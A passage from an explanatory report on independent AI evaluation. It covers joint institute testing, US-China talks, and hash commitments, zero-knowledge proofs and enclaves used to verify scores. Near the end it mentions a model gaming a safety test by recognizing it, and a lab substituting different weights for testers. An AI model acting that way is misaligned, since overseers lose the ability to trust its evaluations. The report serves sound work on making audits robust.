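- In November 2024 the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a knowledge test in 14 languages, the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.
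- In February 2025 Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, while Britain led separate tests of hacking.
- In July 2025 the institutes tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on hacking.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to work out who designed each exercise and who ran the models.

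| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya, the only African member, took on more work between the February and July exercises. In February its staff graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July they built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents needed. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of the four with no record of running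 a model.

The reports don't show whether Kenya wanted to run models and couldn't, or whether the institutes divided the work. Canada has no recorded runs either, so national income alone doesn't explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues also caution that a report may leave out a smaller partner's work.

Hardware cost was probably not the only obstacle. Gemma 2 27B needs about 54 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, so it fits on one data-center chip that rents for a few dollars an hour. Running it would have let Kenya's staff repeat the tests when they disagreed with a grade.

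In the July exercise, the AI graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on which model did the grading. For most types of risk, the disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the exercise, and Kenya did not control the graders, so the people most likely to notice a bad grade in Kiswahili had little power to change the grader. The study can't show that this division of work caused the errors.

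Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on someone else's computers or free credits had at most partial independence. The Uhura team, for example, translated two benchmarks into six African languages and tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, which could have ended their access. This pattern is partly a result of the study's definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Still, modest hardware can be enough for a modest test. One of the two most independent teams, which built a collection of more than 115,000 labeled tweets in South Africa, used university computers and paid cloud services without any dedicated funding.

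The study recommends that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. That would be easy to arrange for open-weight models. It would also make the results more convincing, because two institutes that run the same test separately can catch each other's mistakes. An institute that only grades another's output will miss an error in how the model was run.

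### Have the United States and China agreed on testing?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts. Both quoted passages describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions testing.

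The clearest reference to testing since then came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side. etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026) reports that at a dinner on November 10 he said Washington hoped to exchange best practices with China, in future talks, for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a Chinese state-media account, did not include joint testing among its three likely topics for November: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give China and other countries more say.

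The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but it reports no major breakthrough. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date of the next round of talks.

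Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on required tests would help outsiders only if someone could confirm that the developers had run them. Exchanging best practices wouldn't provide that confirmation, because each side would still have to take the other's word for its results.

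As an easier first step, the two governments could have CAISI and a Chinese institute each run the same public tests on gpt-oss and DeepSeek V4, with settings agreed beforehand, and publish every answer. Neither side would have to reveal secrets or let in foreign inspectors. If their scores matched, each would have a reason to take the other's future reports more seriously. If the scores differed, the published answers would help both sides find out why.

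## Can cryptography or secure hardware replace trust in the checker?

Two governments can compare results by publishing every answer if the model and the test are both public, but not if the model is closed and the test is secret. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model solves 80% of a private test, but won't hand over the weights, and the test's owner won't hand over the questions. Engineers have three tools for this: hash commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves. They reduce how much a skeptic must take on trust and change whom the skeptic must trust.

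### When both sides have secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the problem a formal definition. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and R the information it needs from the other side. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

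Each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need to know which version of the model it is testing, or to look inside it. The developer may want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, which could mean watching the questions as they arrive.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice protects labs much better than evaluators. Testing through a lab's API, for instance, hides the model's weights from the evaluator but reveals the test questions to the lab. A neutral third party could see both the weights and the questions and report the score, which would require no new technology. But the lab and the evaluator would have to agree on that party, and anyone who doubts the result would have to trust it too.

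### Fixing the weights and questions in advance

Hashes, the fingerprints that let OPEN-1B's auditors check each training step, can also fix a file in advance. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct two files with the same hash. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits the publisher to that file without revealing it. For test Y, the protocol could run as follows:

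1. The developer publishes a hash of X's weights.
2. The test holder adds a long random number to a file with the questions, answer key and grading rules, and publishes its hash. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the contents of a short file and confirming the guess by hashing it.
3. The two sides run the test and publish the score.
4. When the holder retires the questions, it publishes the file. The skeptic hashes it and compares the result with the hash from step 2. If they match, the holder did not change a question or an answer after seeing the score.
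5. If the developer later releases the weights or shows them to an auditor, the same comparison reveals whether they are the ones it committed to.

This costs almost nothing, and labs and test owners could start right away. But the hashes don't prove that those weights produced the score. The developer could commit to X and then answer the questions with a stronger model or with help from its staff.

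### Proving that hidden weights produced the answers

A zero-knowledge proof can supply the missing connection. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains, the private information can be a model, and the statement can be that the model reaches a certain accuracy on given test data. For example, X's developer might prove that the weights with a particular hash answer 158 of a specified 198 questions correctly.

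Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system of this kind called ZkAudit. The prover first writes the model's whole calculation as a grid of whole numbers that have to obey fixed equations. Suppose one step divides 18 by 5 and rounds the answer to 4. For a division of a by c with the rounded answer b, the grid must satisfy

2a + c = 2c × b + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c

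Here 41 = 10 × 4 + 1, so the remainder r is 1 and the step passes. If a dishonest prover had written 3 instead of 4, r would be 11, which is too large.

The prover then encodes the grid as polynomials and commits to them. The verifier tests whether the equations hold at randomly chosen points, without repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at a million points at most, and the system chooses from a vastly larger set, so a false calculation has almost no chance of passing.

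Producing a proof takes far longer than checking it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, to prove one training step on a single image for MobileNet v2, an image classifier with only a few million parameters. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At those speeds, proving a single training pass through one of their smaller datasets, which has 1,020 pictures of flowers, would take between 13 and 93 hours.

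Cryptographic proofs still require too much computation for language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive", and the largest open-weight models have a trillion. A reasoning model also writes thousands of tokens per question, and the proof would have to cover the calculation behind each token.

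Zero-knowledge proofs also expose the test questions to the developer, which has to run the test itself to produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues make this criticism of ZkAudit and a similar proposal. A zero-knowledge proof would suit GPQA-Diamond, whose questions are already public, but would spoil a private test. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which many labs consider a trade secret.

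### Could a proof rule out contamination?

Proofs of training may be more useful to a skeptic than proofs of a score, because they could cover claims that otherwise only insiders can check. In ZkAudit, the developer commits to its training data and model weights, and proves that training on the data produced those weights. It can then answer questions about the data without showing them to anyone. OPEN-1B's auditors, by contrast, need to see the training data to replay a step.

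In one demonstration, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues produced a proof showing whether any of the flower pictures resembled a copyright holder's image. The same method could in principle show that no training document resembles a question in test Y. If the developer left incriminating documents out of its commitment, the proof of training would fail. But the developer could still train on reworded questions that the similarity check misses, and the system does not detect deliberately poisoned data.

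The flower audit cost $108, or about 10 cents a picture. At the same price per item, auditing a billion documents would cost $100 million, though this is only a rough comparison because text and pictures need different calculations. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work on proofs of training as an early effort to get beyond toy examples.

### Running the test inside a sealed chip

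A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. Both sides send their secrets into it, and the enclave runs the test and releases the score. The skeptic's main evidence is a hardware attestation, a signed statement of which code ran. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
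2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. An employee of the cloud company who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next before starting it. The chip signs the list of hashes.
4. The developer and the test holder each send the enclave a fresh random number, which the signed report has to include, so that nobody can reuse an old report. They compare the hashes with those of software that they, or someone they trust, have read and rebuilt from its source code.
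5. If everything matches, they send in the weights and the questions over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, sends out the result and shuts down.

Each side may also want to hide parts of its code. PySyft, evaluation software from the nonprofit OpenMined, has a tool for this. A developer can black out code that uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the code won't leak the questions, without reading all of it.

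This arrangement replaces trust in the checker with trust in several other parties. The chip maker must have kept its keys safe and must not conspire with the cloud company. The chip maker's lowest-level software is usually closed, so nobody else can inspect it, and somebody competent must have read the rest of the code. The chip must also have no serious flaw. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites three kinds of attack that researchers have found against enclaves, including one that gives the processor false information about where data are in memory.

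*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties will trust only cryptography, and enclaves where they will trust the hardware. For large language models, only enclaves are currently fast enough, so the choice is mostly theoretical.

### What the first trials cost

The first trial across two organizations was in 2024, when OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes running GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The model and the data were already public, so nothing secret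 was at risk, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, in Amazon's enclaves. The enclaves ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips and had little memory, so the researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

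| Where Llama 3.1 8B ran | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores without an enclave, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| AI chip without an enclave, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on an AI chip, according to the paper's table. The introduction gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining overhead came from doing without an AI chip.

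A bigger concern is that the version in the enclave scored 7.5 points lower than the 16-bit version, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the compression and a smaller context size. An enclave can attest that it made the compressed weights from the full ones, but this doesn't show that the two versions behave alike.

Newer AI chips have their own enclaves, which should reduce both problems. In June, Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, reported a test by Pour Demain, a policy organization, which ran tools for examining a model's internal calculations inside Tinfoil's enclaves. The overhead was 33% to 38%. Tinfoil has an obvious interest in the result, but that overhead would be acceptable if the enclaves let an evaluator look inside a closed model without taking the weights away.

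### Google's double-blind tests

In August 2026 Isaac and colleagues announced the first tests of this kind in which the model weights and the test prompts were both real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

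In their technical report on the tests, Trask and colleagues are open about how far the setup fell short of their own design:

- Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary parts that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build requires private signing keys.
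- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud company and the verifier. An enclave is supposed to protect the evaluator even from a dishonest cloud company, but here the evaluator still had to trust Google quite a lot. There is no sign that Google abused this position, and these tests were much better protected than an ordinary API test. But the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" in the report's abstract overstates the protection AVERI got.

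The report also doesn't include a score, so it shows that the method works on a real closed model but not how safe Gemini is. It doesn't measure the slowdown either. Its figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. Every author works for an organization that took part.

The model fit on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. The largest models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues name multi-chip setups as their next step. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model.

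When both sides keep secrets, not even the developer can point out that a grader misread an answer. Bucknall and colleagues accept that evaluators need scrutiny and suggest that an official body could accredit them. That is probably sensible, but it again requires trust in a checker.

### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

The US government is interested in the same software. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). They will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI systems when the models, data or benchmarks have to stay confidential, and the findings are meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement gives workforce and productivity effects as examples of what evaluators might measure, but it doesn't name a lab, model or deadline.

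With an enclave, CAISI could run private tests such as PortBench on closed models without revealing the questions to the developer.

### The owner can still refuse

Most questions about how people use a model depend on customer data, which even embedded evaluators are not allowed to see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a simpler method that OpenMined has tried for such data. The French video site Dailymotion put its recommendation data on a secure server and gave outside researchers an invented sample with the same structure. The researchers used the sample to write their analysis code, then Dailymotion approved the code, ran it on the real data and gave them only the results. They found that the site did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

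A lab could use this method to let outsiders test a claim that almost none of its users get help with weapons. The outsiders would have to trust that the lab had not deleted any records beforehand. OpenMined hopes to prevent such deletions in later versions.

Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security or intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for keeping researchers out. This conclusion was optimistic in early 2025, when the only enclave trial had used public files, but it is more convincing after Google's tests. They point out that in every deployment until then, the owner could reject any question, so they want laws requiring companies to accept important research. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

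### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even if the mathematics is sound, the chip has no flaws and nobody cheats, the skeptic learns only that specific weights got a specific score on specific questions. Several doubts about the original claim would remain.

Cryptography and secure hardware can't show whether a test measures what it is meant to. An enclave would have attested scores on SWE-bench Verified, including the 82 problems that OpenAI later judged faulty. It would also have attested a perfect safety score from a model that behaved well because it recognized the test. A model can recognize a test even when the questions are hidden from its developer, because the model still has to read them.

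An AI company could supply different weights for a test than the ones its customers use. Bucknall and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in Volkswagen's cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs to detect an official test, and ran the emission controls properly only then. An AI company wouldn't need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

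In a design by Schnabl and colleagues, the model that serves customers also runs in an enclave, which won't start if the hash of the model's weights differs from the one in the audit. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score. Outsiders could then check which model a closed API is running and detect silent updates, but the company would have to run its whole service in enclaves. The hash would also have to cover any safety filter or hidden instructions.

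**A proof of one score doesn't show whether it was the best of many.** A lab can commit to 27 variants and publish the proof for only one. *Attestable Audits* describes a protocol in which the enclave posts every result to a public log, so readers could count the attempts. In Google's tests, the two parties could choose who received the result, and a lab and an evaluator could agree to withhold a bad one. No log would reveal practice runs of a public test on the lab's own computers.

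The two countries may not both trust the chip maker. The trials relied on technology from AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and Amazon, all American companies. A skeptic in Beijing could reasonably worry that the US government might obtain a signing key and forge an attestation. A skeptic in Washington would have the same worry about an enclave made in China.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on enclaves from several makers, so that each side can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a forged score less likely but a leak more likely, because each enclave holds a copy of the weights and the test questions. Suppose each of two enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. There is a 0.25% chance that both are compromised, which would leave no reliable result, and a 9.75% chance that at least one is, which could expose the weights and the questions. A lab with valuable weights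 would probably refuse, especially if one of the enclaves belonged to a rival country.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem. Like a Lean proof, they can be checked on any computer, regardless of who made its chips, and the developer doesn't have to share the model's weights. If they required little enough computation to be practical for large models, a skeptic in Beijing could verify an American lab's score on a public test without an account, an invitation or an American chip.
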